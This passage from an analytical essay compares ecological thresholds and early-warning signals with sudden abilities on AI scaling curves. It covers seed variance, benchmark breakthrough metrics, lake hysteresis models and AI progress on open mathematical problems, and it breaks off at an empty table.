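A model with 48 billion parameters, halfway between the two models on a logarithmic axis, would have helped locate the change. If the gain were steady, it would have scored about 44%. A score near 8% or 80% would have shown that most of the change took place within a fourfold range of sizes. It would not have proved a jump, since the curve could have been steep but smooth within that range. When the tested models differ tenfold in size, researchers can say only that a change happened somewhere between those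 sizes.

Sandel (2015) uses the term "perceived scale-dependence" for results that only appear to depend on scale because the data or models are imperfect. Some sudden abilities may be the AI equivalent, produced by gaps in size between the models tested. Training more sizes is expensive, but developers can get a finer grain cheaply by testing copies saved during training, as Du and colleagues did. A half-trained large model differs from a fully trained small one, so the curve then describes something different, although in that experiment the two scored about the same when their loss was equal.

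The extent of a study can also mislead. Jackson and Fahrig (2015) reviewed research on how species respond to the surrounding landscape. 44% of the species responded most strongly at the smallest or largest scale tested, which suggests that a better scale lay outside the range. Similarly, if an ability first appears in the largest model tested, researchers can't tell whether its score has levelled off or just begun to climb.

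Adding other model families widens the extent and creates the same problem as combining the two forests. Larger models may do better within each family, but a newer model can beat a much larger old one, as LLaMA beat GPT-3. If the larger models on a graph mostly come from an older family, size may appear to have no effect or even to hurt performance.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the period it covers. Wiens warns against "pseudopredictions", which look accurate only because the period is too short for anything to change, like using one photograph of a forest to predict another taken moments later. A forecast that next month's minor update will have the same abilities as this month's model can be correct for much the same reason. A long run of such successes is weak evidence about what will happen at the next large increase in scale.

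### One training run or the average of many

Each point on a scaling curve usually stands for a single training run, because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly. But training involves chance, in the random starting parameters and in the order of the training text. Suppose that a developer trains ten models at each of five sizes, and every one of them scores either 5% or 90%:

| Size | Runs that score 90% | Average score | Most common score |
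|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | 4 of 10 | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 56% | 90% |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | 73% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at every step, although no run scored between 5% and 90%. The most common score jumps between the third size and the fourth. A developer who trained only one model per size would also see a jump, but where it appeared would depend on chance. The smooth curve and the jump both correctly describe the same 50 runs.

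Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in real networks. They trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size they trained 200 copies that differed only in their random seeds, which determine the chance events in training. At many sizes, some copies could add the longer numbers and the rest mostly failed, with the scores forming two distinct groups. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose much more gradually.

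One change was abrupt even in the full set of runs. No copy succeeded below a certain size, but a separate group of successful copies appeared at three layers when the researchers varied the network's depth, and at two attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another) when they varied its width. Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity for the task. Most copies still failed at that size, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

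The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so an all-or-nothing metric does not explain them. This counts against the view that smooth metrics always reveal smooth progress. Copies of the same size also differed, which counts against treating a threshold as fixed for a given model size.

An average score can hide large differences between models, as an experiment on grammar shows. The models had to turn statements into questions after seeing examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler one based on word order. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. If 70% of the larger networks had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their average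 would also have been about 70%, though few of them would have behaved like the smaller networks.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised some of their final parts and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the text, the copies of the smaller model split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above, while all copies of the larger model scored around 25% or better. Guessing would give 25%, so the split mainly separates models that had learned to answer in the right format from those that had not. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model from scratch, and these experiments can't show how often such splits occur at that scale.

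They still matter for safety tests. In the table above, a developer who trained one model of the second size would have an 80% chance of finding the ability absent, though another run with the same settings could have it. Even ten failures in a row would happen 11% of the time if each run had a 20% chance of success. A company deciding whether to release a model needs that model's own score, and the average over other runs is of little use. When deciding whether to start training, the company needs the probability that the run will produce the ability.

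Averaging over test questions can also hide sudden changes. If a model's answers to 100 questions each change from wrong to right at a different model size, the benchmark score rises smoothly. A tester who cares about one of those questions, such as how to make a particular poison, would see a sudden change.

### A new description inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues look for emergence inside the network, in a coarse description that predicts the network's behavior from a few internal variables. Good scores alone can't show that such a description exists, because a model might do well by having absorbed a huge number of separate rules from its training text.

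One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a network that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to have formed an internal picture of the board, although nobody had shown it one and the network had not been scaled up. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about this case because another study described the supposed picture as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

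Their criterion conflicts with Ryan's. A coarse description of a network covers the same components as a detailed one, so Ryan would call the result weak emergence, which reflects a limitation of the observer. Ryan could count the internal board as novel emergence only if the whole set of neurons that represents it contains information that no smaller part of the set does.

Researchers could test the criterion on addition, where Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. They might propose that the model keeps one value for each column and a record of what to carry, then use only this description to predict its answers to new sums, including its mistakes. They could then alter the value for the tens and check whether the answer changes as predicted. They would also have to show that the description is much simpler than a list of the model's separate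 rules. According to *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (2024), Ryan's definition also led to tests of how far a description can be compressed. Krakauer and colleagues give no cutoff for how simple the description must be, so researchers would need to agree on one before looking at the results.

A positive result would help a forecaster judge how far an ability extends. A model that adds column by column should handle sums unlike those in the test, while one that relies on many special rules may not. Scores on familiar problems can't always distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues' one-layer networks perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer ones.

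The criterion is much less useful for predicting when an ability will appear. Researchers can apply it only to a network that already exists, and Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know in advance which tasks models will master by growing and which require a reorganisation. The criterion also doesn't measure danger. A model that writes working attack code from thousands of special rules would fail the test for emergence, but a company would have as much reason to withhold it as a model that passed.

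## Telling a threshold from a steep curve

A score that rises sharply may be following a steep curve, or the variable driving it may have passed a threshold, a value beyond which the score changes much faster than before. Ecologists distinguish both from a regime shift, in which an ecosystem moves to a different self-maintaining state and may stay there after the original conditions return.

### A lake that remembers

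Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, describe all of these with one small model. Let $x$ be the amount of nutrients held in a lake's algae, which make the water murky. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + r\,\frac{x^p}{x^p + h^p}$$

Here $a$ is the input of nutrients from outside, $b$ is the rate at which the lake loses them, and the last term is recycling within the lake. Recycling picks up when $x$ is near $h$ and levels off at $r$. The exponent $p$ sets how abruptly it picks up.

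Suppose $b$, $r$ and $h$ all equal 1, and the input rises in steps from 0.3 to 0.7 and then falls again. The table gives the murkiness at which each lake settles.

| Lake | Input 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Back to 0.5 | Back to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recycling ($r$ = 0) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gradual recycling ($p$ = 3) | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Abrupt recycling ($p$ = 8) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.68 | 1.45 | 0.30 |

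With gradual recycling, murkiness rises about 1.5 times as fast as the input when the input is 0.3, and about six times as fast when it is 0.46. Whether 0.46 counts as a threshold depends on how large a difference qualifies as "much faster". The lake clears along the same curve when the input falls, so a manager who lets the input rise too far can reverse the effect by lowering it again.

The lake with abrupt recycling hardly reacts until the input reaches about 0.66. Then it jumps to more than twice its former murkiness, and it doesn't clear until the input falls to about 0.39. Ecologists call this gap between the switching points hysteresis. It can occur only if recycling at some point grows faster than losses as $x$ increases. With $p$ = 8, recycling grows up to twice as fast as losses, but with $p$ = 3 it grows slightly more slowly than losses even at its fastest.

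At inputs between 0.39 and 0.66, the lake's state depends on its history. At an input of 0.5, it can be clear ($x$ = 0.50) or murky ($x$ = 1.45), and the border between the two states is at $x$ = 1. A storm that stirred up enough nutrients to push $x$ above 1 would turn a clear lake murky without any change in the input.

In real shallow lakes, underwater plants provide much of the feedback. They keep the water clear enough to get the light they need, and they die if it becomes too murky. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, stoneworts disappeared in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus increased. They came back in the 1990s, after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they vanished. A lake with both deep and shallow water may change gradually as a whole, even if each patch of plants collapses abruptly, because plants die first in the deepest parts.

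### Evidence for two states

To distinguish a threshold from a steep curve, researchers need closely spaced observations on both sides of the suspected threshold, and they must show that a sharp bend fits those observations better than a smooth curve does. On many scaling curves, the gaps between model sizes are too wide for this test.

Evidence for a regime shift must show that the same conditions can support two different states. Scheffer and colleagues warn that neither a large change nor a feedback is enough. The lake with gradual recycling has both, yet it has only one state for each input. They found that the best cases combine repeated shifts, studies of the feedback and a model that fits the field data.

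One of their own examples, a graph of the North Pacific averaged from 31 climatic and 69 biological records, shows how easily a change over time can mislead. The graph has abrupt shifts around 1977 and 1989, but Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, point out that longer records make them look like parts of a regular cycle lasting decades.

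Schröder and colleagues therefore looked for experiments. An experimenter can raise the driving variable and lower it again to see whether the system switches back at a different value, or disturb the system heavily and see whether it recovers. The experimenter can also start several tanks with different mixtures of species and see whether they stay different under the same conditions, or treat a set of tanks identically and see whether they settle into distinct states. In each case the states must last until all the original organisms have died and been replaced. Otherwise the experimenter may only be watching a slow recovery.

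They found 35 such experiments. In 14, the design could not settle the question, usually because the experiment was too short. Of the other 21, 13 found alternative states and 8 found none. Alternative states appeared in 10 of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments, compared with 3 of the 9 in the field. Variable weather may hide alternative states in the field, or laboratory conditions may produce states that rarely occur outdoors.

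By 2005, only one conclusive experiment had both raised and lowered the driving variable, and it used baker's yeast. Two experiments had manipulated whole ecosystems, both shallow lakes, but one found no alternative states and the other was not a proper test. The evidence for regime shifts in shallow lakes, the best-known example, therefore came from field records, smaller experiments and models. Capon and colleagues (2015) reviewed freshwater studies and found that most of those that referred to alternative states lacked convincing evidence or suitable data.

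### A search through 4,601 results

Environmental policy often assumes that ecologists can find thresholds and keep human pressure below them. Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*. They took 36 sets of results from published meta-analyses, which pool many studies of the same question. The sets contained 4,601 results, nearly all from field experiments or field observations, on pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. Each result compared a disturbed site with an undisturbed one:

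$$\text{LRR} = \ln\frac{\text{disturbed}}{\text{undisturbed}}$$

If a fertilised meadow grows 300 grams of plants per square metre and an unfertilised one grows 200, the log response ratio is ln(300/200), or 0.41. Hillebrand and colleagues ordered the results within each set by the strength of the pressure and applied three tests.

One test asked whether responses depend on pressure at all. If $x$ is the strength of the pressure and $y$ the response, it calculates

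$$\text{KL} = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

which is zero if responses have the same distribution at every pressure. To see what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the pressures among the results 10,000 times. A second test looked for a change in the spread of responses, because results should become more varied where some sites have crossed a threshold and others have not. It compared the widest and narrowest ranges containing the middle 90% of responses, leaving out extremes. The last, Hartigan's dip test, checked whether the responses formed two or more separate groups, as they should if ecosystems have alternative states.

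Responses depended on pressure in 23 of the 36 sets. The spread changed significantly in eight, but in two of these it shrank, and in three it grew only at the highest pressure. That left three sets that seemed to show a threshold: land use and mammals, warming and corals, and fertiliser and microbial respiration. At the usual 5% level, 36 tests would give about two significant results by chance. The dip test found no separate groups in any set.

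The main question about the study is whether these tests could have found a threshold. Hillebrand and colleagues tried them on artificial data and found that they worked well without noise, but the article is inconsistent about how well they work with it. According to the results section, thresholds are reliably detectable only in nearly ideal data, whereas the methods section reports high reliability until the noise is about half the size of the signal. The claim in the methods section also covers the test for any dependence on pressure, which can't identify a threshold because it also responds to gradual change.

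A rough calculation suggests that the dip test had little chance of detecting a threshold in the pooled data. Two equally large groups with the same bell-shaped variation show two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Even at the weakest pressures, responses ranged beyond fivefold changes. If 95% of responses fall within a fivefold increase or decrease, the standard deviation is about 0.82 on the natural logarithmic scale. A threshold would then have to change the response by a further factor of about five to produce two peaks, so a pollutant that abruptly halved plant growth would not be detected.

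Pooling also blurs thresholds that occur at different pressures. If 100 lakes each turn murky at a different phosphorus level, and these levels are evenly spread, the share of murky lakes rises in a straight line as phosphorus increases. Lade and colleagues (2021) made this objection in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, arguing that failing to find thresholds across cases does not cancel the evidence from individual ecosystems. A journal's *Special feature* on long-term records also objected, citing several past ecosystem reorganisations preserved in sediments. Hillebrand and colleagues had conceded that their experiments rarely lasted more than tens of generations, but argued that nobody could ever refute a theory of thresholds if its defenders could always ask for more time.

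The two sides disagree most about what managers should do. Lade and colleagues cite experiments in which fishers who knew that a threshold existed avoided it without knowing exactly where it was. Hillebrand and colleagues fear that people who expect a threshold will treat everything below it as safe, although their data contain large responses to very weak pressures. Both could be right, since a manager can keep well away from a suspected threshold and still measure the damage below it. But the study by Hillebrand and colleagues is evidence against using the pooled results of many lakes to set a limit for one.

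### Breakthroughs on benchmarks

AI researchers also tried to measure abruptness. In 2022 the BIG-bench team gave each task a score for breakthroughness and another for linearity. If $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the results of successively larger models and $\Delta y$ is the change from one to the next, then for a task on which larger models do better

$$\text{breakthroughness} = \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(\Delta y)^2}}, \qquad \text{linearity} = \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\,(\Delta y)^2}}$$

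BIG-bench's linearity and breakthroughness scores both divide the overall change in results by a typical step size, but breakthroughness uses the median instead of the mean, so one huge step barely affects the divisor. Results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80 score 80 on breakthroughness but only about 2 on linearity, while results that rise in equal steps score the same on both. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later used breakthroughness to search for jumps. The BIG-bench team found that tasks with gradual improvement often depended on knowledge, and that breakthroughs often occurred on tasks with several steps or an unforgiving metric.

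Neither score can distinguish a threshold from a steep curve. Suppose the odds of a right answer rise smoothly, by about twentyfold with each step up in model size. Five successive models might score 0.0006%, 0.01%, 0.2%, 4.7% and 50%, which gives a breakthroughness of 16. If the researchers drop the smallest model and add the next larger one, which scores 95%, breakthroughness falls to 3, even though the underlying curve is the same.

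Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often benchmark scores follow a simple trend at all. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted scores from loss, using a formula of the kind

$$\text{score} = a\,e^{c \times \text{loss}} + b$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to each task. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend or made a breakthrough.

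So the remaining 61% are not all sudden abilities. A breakthrough in this classification can also be an S-shaped curve, which is smooth but hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. Some tasks without a visible trend may have an undetected one. When Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks, three of the tasks behaved differently in the two studies. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend appeared when the range was wider.

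Poor tuning can also bend a curve. Developers tune a model by choosing settings before training, such as how much each training step changes the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling curves for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no reliable trend with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size. The trend was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

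Small models were harder to tune. About 8% of random combinations of settings came close to the best result for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four combinations at each size therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The smaller model will often perform worse than it could have, which can make steady progress look like a sudden improvement at larger sizes.

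Hysteresis doesn't arise on a scaling curve, because every point is a separate model that started from random parameters. It could arise within one model, for example if a developer trained it on new data, then went back to the old data and found that a new behaviour remained.

### What to put on the horizontal axis

To identify a threshold, a researcher must know what drives the change. Training computation was a reasonable choice of driver when developers improved models mostly by making them larger. Kaplan now writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year.

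Suppose a company trains two models a year apart, each with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. On a graph of performance against training computation, any improvement appears as a vertical jump. If the researchers multiply the newer model's computation by six to allow for better algorithms, its point moves right to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the same improvement appears as a slope.

This correction is partly circular, a weakness Whittaker's critics would recognise. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from how much less computation a newer model needs to reach the same level of performance. If they then plot performance against the corrected computation, the horizontal axis is partly derived from the vertical one, just as Whittaker derived a moisture scale from the trees. An average of sixfold a year can also hide a year in which most of the progress came from one new method.

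Loss avoids the problem of counting operations, but it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. If capability were plotted against loss, that 15.5-point difference would appear as a vertical jump. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their values.

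A capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale. A common method gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $\alpha$, and assumes that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

If $C$ rises from 130 to 150 in steps of five, a benchmark with $D$ = 142.5 and $\alpha$ = 0.5 gives scores of 0.2%, 2%, 22%, 78% and 98%. Someone who watched only that benchmark would report a jump, even though the index rose steadily. But that rise is steady only if the assumed curve is right, since a different curve would stretch or compress parts of the scale.

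Plotting an index against time avoids having to choose a driver. Google DeepMind did this in October 2026 and, according to the news site Decrypt, found a steady rise in its internal index. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment. If that is right, Argon would be closer to the trend if the horizontal axis included computation. Even if it is wrong, one model above a trend is weak evidence of a break. To show a break, the next few models would also have to stay above the old trend, by more than earlier models usually deviated from it.

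Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking other quantities, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how companies divide their computation. That share would be a poor driving variable, because Schröder and colleagues require a driver to be external, meaning that it affects the system but the system does not affect it. Better models do more research, and that research produces better models, so the share is part of the system, like the nutrients that a lake recycles. This feedback can make progress steeper, but as with the lakes, finding it does not prove that there is a threshold.

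### Thirty-two open problems in six months

In mathematics the change has been abrupt. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, by AI or by people with heavy help from it. The earlier record for a whole year was four.

Such a count can come from a smooth rise in ability. Suppose that each problem has a difficulty, that the difficulties of the 100 problems follow a bell curve, and that AI solves a problem once its ability exceeds the difficulty. Ability rises by the same amount, 1.4 standard deviations of difficulty, every six months:

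| Half-year | Ability at the end, relative to the average problem | Solved so far | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.75 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −0.35 | 36 | 32 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 85 | 49 |
| 5 | 2.45 | 99 | 14 |

The number of newly solved problems rises from 4 to 32 even though ability doesn't jump in the third half-year. The numbers are invented to match the record, but one reason to expect this pattern is that mathematicians had already solved the easier problems. An AI improving steadily towards their level would add nothing to the list. Once it passed them, it would solve many of the remaining problems in a short time.

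The order of events fits a gradual rise fairly well. Models that people had mocked for failing at multiplication won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025. In August 2026, AI's greatest mathematical successes were with the problems of Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. But a sudden jump could have occurred somewhere in this sequence, and three months is a very short time to go from Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis.

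The number of results also depends on how many problems are posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released results on 372 of them in one day, a rate of 9%. A company that posed only 40 similar problems to the same model would have expected about four results. A hundredfold increase in the number of problems posed can therefore look like a leap in ability. Releasing all the results on one day can also make progress look more sudden than it was, because the work may have taken months.

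The definition of "solved" also matters. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the total is about 234, or 335 if special cases count. A record of partial results would work like a finer metric. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) keeps such a record, and in its October edition 243 of the 500 problems were open but had solved subcases. The site also keeps resolved problems on the list at their original ranks, so no one can choose the list after seeing the results. However, the ranks reflect importance as judged by language models, and an important problem is not necessarily difficult.

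If one new technique had caused a break, many of the solutions might be of one kind. djbinder checked whether AI was mainly finding counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report a similar share for OpenAI's release (78 out of 372). This is evidence against a break caused by a new way of finding counterexamples, but a new technique could also have helped with general proofs.

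The best evidence would come from giving older models the same problems with the same budget. If OpenAI gave its 4,000 problems to a series of earlier models and they produced 0, 4 and 40 results, compared with the 372 it already has, the success rate would have risen roughly tenfold with each model, and the jump in the count would be part of a smooth curve. If the earlier models all produced none, a break would be more likely, though a model with a success rate of one in 10,000 would still have about a 67% chance of solving nothing. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computation. If each attempt cost that much, testing one older model would cost $400,000 to $4 million, which a large AI company could afford but most outside researchers could not. The older models would also have to be copies from before the release, because a model that had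 since learned from the published proofs could repeat them.

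## Looking for warning signs before the change

Some ecosystems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, the value of the driving variable at which their current state stops being stable. Ecologists call this critical slowing down and have tried to use it to predict regime shifts. AI researchers instead look for traces of an ability in models that still fail the usual tests for it. Researchers in both fields have mostly tried their methods on changes they already knew had happened.

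### Why recovery slows

The model lake with abrupt recycling, which turned murky when its nutrient input reached about 0.66, shows how this works. Suppose a storm stirs up a little extra nutrient. The lake gets rid of the excess at the rate

$$\lambda = b - r\,\frac{d}{dx}\left(\frac{x^p}{x^p + h^p}\right)$$

which is the rate of loss minus the extra recycling that the excess sets off. At low inputs there is almost no extra recycling. Near the tipping point, it nearly cancels the loss.

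| Nutrient input | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murkiness | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Recovery rate | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Time for half the excess to go | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Someone who measured only the lake's murkiness would see it rise roughly in step with the input and would miss that recovery became almost three times slower. But most of that slowing happens near the tipping point. At an input of 0.5, three quarters of the way there, the lake recovers only 7% more slowly than at 0.3.

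Ecologists can rarely disturb a lake just to time its recovery, so they look for the effect of slow recovery on its ordinary fluctuations. The simplest model of these is a first-order autoregressive process:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the lake's deviation from its average on day $t$, $a$ is now the share of a deviation that remains a day later, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random shock with variance $\sigma^2$. If the fluctuations have the same variance $V$ every day, then $V = a^2V + \sigma^2$, which gives

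$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

When $a$ = 0.5, the variance is 1.33σ², and less than 1% of a deviation is left after a week. When $a$ = 0.9, the variance is 5.26σ², and 48% is left. The variance nearly quadruples although the shocks are no larger, because the effect of each shock lasts longer and later shocks add to it. Autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's value and the next, equals $a$ in this model, so it rises too.

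Ecologists check both variance and autocorrelation because either can mislead. If the weather became twice as rough, σ² would quadruple, and a lake with $a$ = 0.5 would have a variance of 5.33 times the old σ². That is almost the same rise, but the lake would still recover as quickly as before and its autocorrelation would still be 0.5.

Recovery can be slow even when no jump is coming. In the model lake, the recovery rate is one divided by the steepness of the curve of murkiness against input. The lake with gradual recycling has no tipping point, but its recovery rate falls to about 0.16 where its curve is steepest, lower than any rate in the table. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, likewise report that the signals can precede non-catastrophic transitions. They add that in some models recovery speeds up before the change.

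*Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed that in fairly simple ecological models, the most commonly used early warning signals can be absent before a catastrophic collapse. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) found whole classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no such transitions.

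### The lake with added bass

The best-known field test is a whole-lake experiment by Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*. Small fish dominated the lake and ate its zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The researchers added largemouth bass, which eat small fish, and expected larger zooplankton to become more common. A nearby lake that bass already dominated served as a reference. It had the same weather, so any change seen only in the first lake was probably due to the added bass.

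The lake had 39 adult bass at the start. Carpenter and colleagues added 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass produced about 1,280 young in 2009. Every day in summer, the researchers measured chlorophyll, which shows how much algae the water contains, and calculated its variance and recovery rate over the previous 28 days. In 2009 and early 2010, the variance was at times much higher than in the reference lake, and the recovery rate fell close to zero. By late summer 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll.

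Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the warnings appeared more than a year before the transition was complete. This is good evidence that a whole lake can produce the predicted signals, but measuring from completion makes the warnings look early, because the food web was already reorganising when most of them appeared. The researchers had also expected zooplankton and algae to rise and fall in cycles during the reorganisation, and such cycles would raise the variance even if the lake were not close to a tipping point. The experiment was not designed to show whether anyone could still have stopped the change.

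Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they created ideal conditions for detecting a signal. They changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a reference for comparison. Carpenter told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that the method requires intense and continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

### Missed collapses and false alarms

One successful warning does not show how often the method would fail. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) estimated the failure rate for three records: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank and an Antarctic ice core. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, and simulated 500 new records from each model. They looked for rising variance in the simulated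 records and set the alarm level so that 5% of the stable systems would trigger it.

| Record | Observations | Detected by rising variance | Detected by comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, variance rose about as often in stable systems as in those approaching a tipping point, so it was useless as a warning sign. To catch 90% of the transitions, an observer would have had to accept false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of the stable systems.

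The last column gives results for a method that compares how well the two models explain the whole record. This method did much better, but the figures for both methods are best cases, because the simulated systems behaved exactly as the theory assumes. The 100% for the ice core means the method would work if the fitted model were right. It doesn't prove that the climate was approaching a tipping point.

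Even the best result for variance would be hard to use. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a tipping point. With a 25% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, a manager would get 25 correct warnings and 45 false ones, and miss 75 lakes.

Choosing which records to study can also create false evidence, as Boettiger and Hastings explained in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). The fallacy is to assume that a person whose shoes match a footprint is probably guilty because nearly every guilty person's shoes would match, when most people with matching shoes may be innocent. Boettiger and Hastings simulated stable populations, some of which crashed by chance, and found that those that crashed showed false warning signals more often. A population has to drift far from its usual size before it can crash this way, and a long drift raises both variance and autocorrelation.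 An ecologist who searches old records for famous collapses will tend to pick out such cases and may mistake chance fluctuations for a warning. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), their follow-up, adds that any large deviation can mislead in this way, whether or not the population ends up in a different state.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, avoided this bias by including records without a transition. They took long plankton records from nine lakes and first checked which lakes had passed a tipping point. A record had to show a sudden change over time, a sudden response to gradually changing conditions, and two separate groups of values, with signs that the lake's state depended on its history. Only four of the 18 records of total phytoplankton or zooplankton met these criteria. Several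 lakes had changed abruptly in some other way.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the warning signals on 44 series of measurements from before a transition and 242 series without one. The best group of methods combined several plankton series and added new data step by step. It classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the uncertainty ranges for both figures included 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Both figures also somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the data-cleaning method that worked best on the lakes with transitions.

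Detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates, as results from a machine-learning model called EWSNet show. In monthly data, one version of the model detected 92% of the approaching transitions but correctly identified only 20% of the series without one. At those rates, it would give about 40 correct warnings and 194 false ones on the series in this study. After the researchers changed how they scaled the data, it correctly identified 77% of the series without a transition but only 12% of those with one.

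Some of the apparent failures may be mistakes in the classification, which O'Brien and colleagues call a best guess. They also tested individual kinds of plankton, not all of which show the slowing of the whole lake. But a manager would face the same difficulties without knowing which lakes had changed.

### Counting very rare successes

Critical slowing down occurs when an ecosystem near a tipping point takes longer to recover from disturbances. It has no direct equivalent on a scaling curve, which compares separate models and so has no recovery time to measure. Forecasters can instead look for successes too rare to show up in an ordinary test.

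*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called PassUntil to look for such warning signs. A model keeps generating answers to a question until one or two pass an automatic check, or until it has made about 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000, whereas on a normal test the model would almost certainly have scored zero.

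The forecast extends these tiny rates to larger models. By the reasoning that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo applied to exact match, a model with $N$ parameters should have the success rate

$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the smaller models. Suppose that a model with 100 million parameters succeeds 0.01% of the time and one with a billion succeeds 1% of the time. The exponent has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in size, a model with 10 billion parameters should succeed 10% of the time and one with 100 billion 32% of the time.

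Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different collections of text. They used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion.

| Task | Predicted | Actual | Error relative to actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
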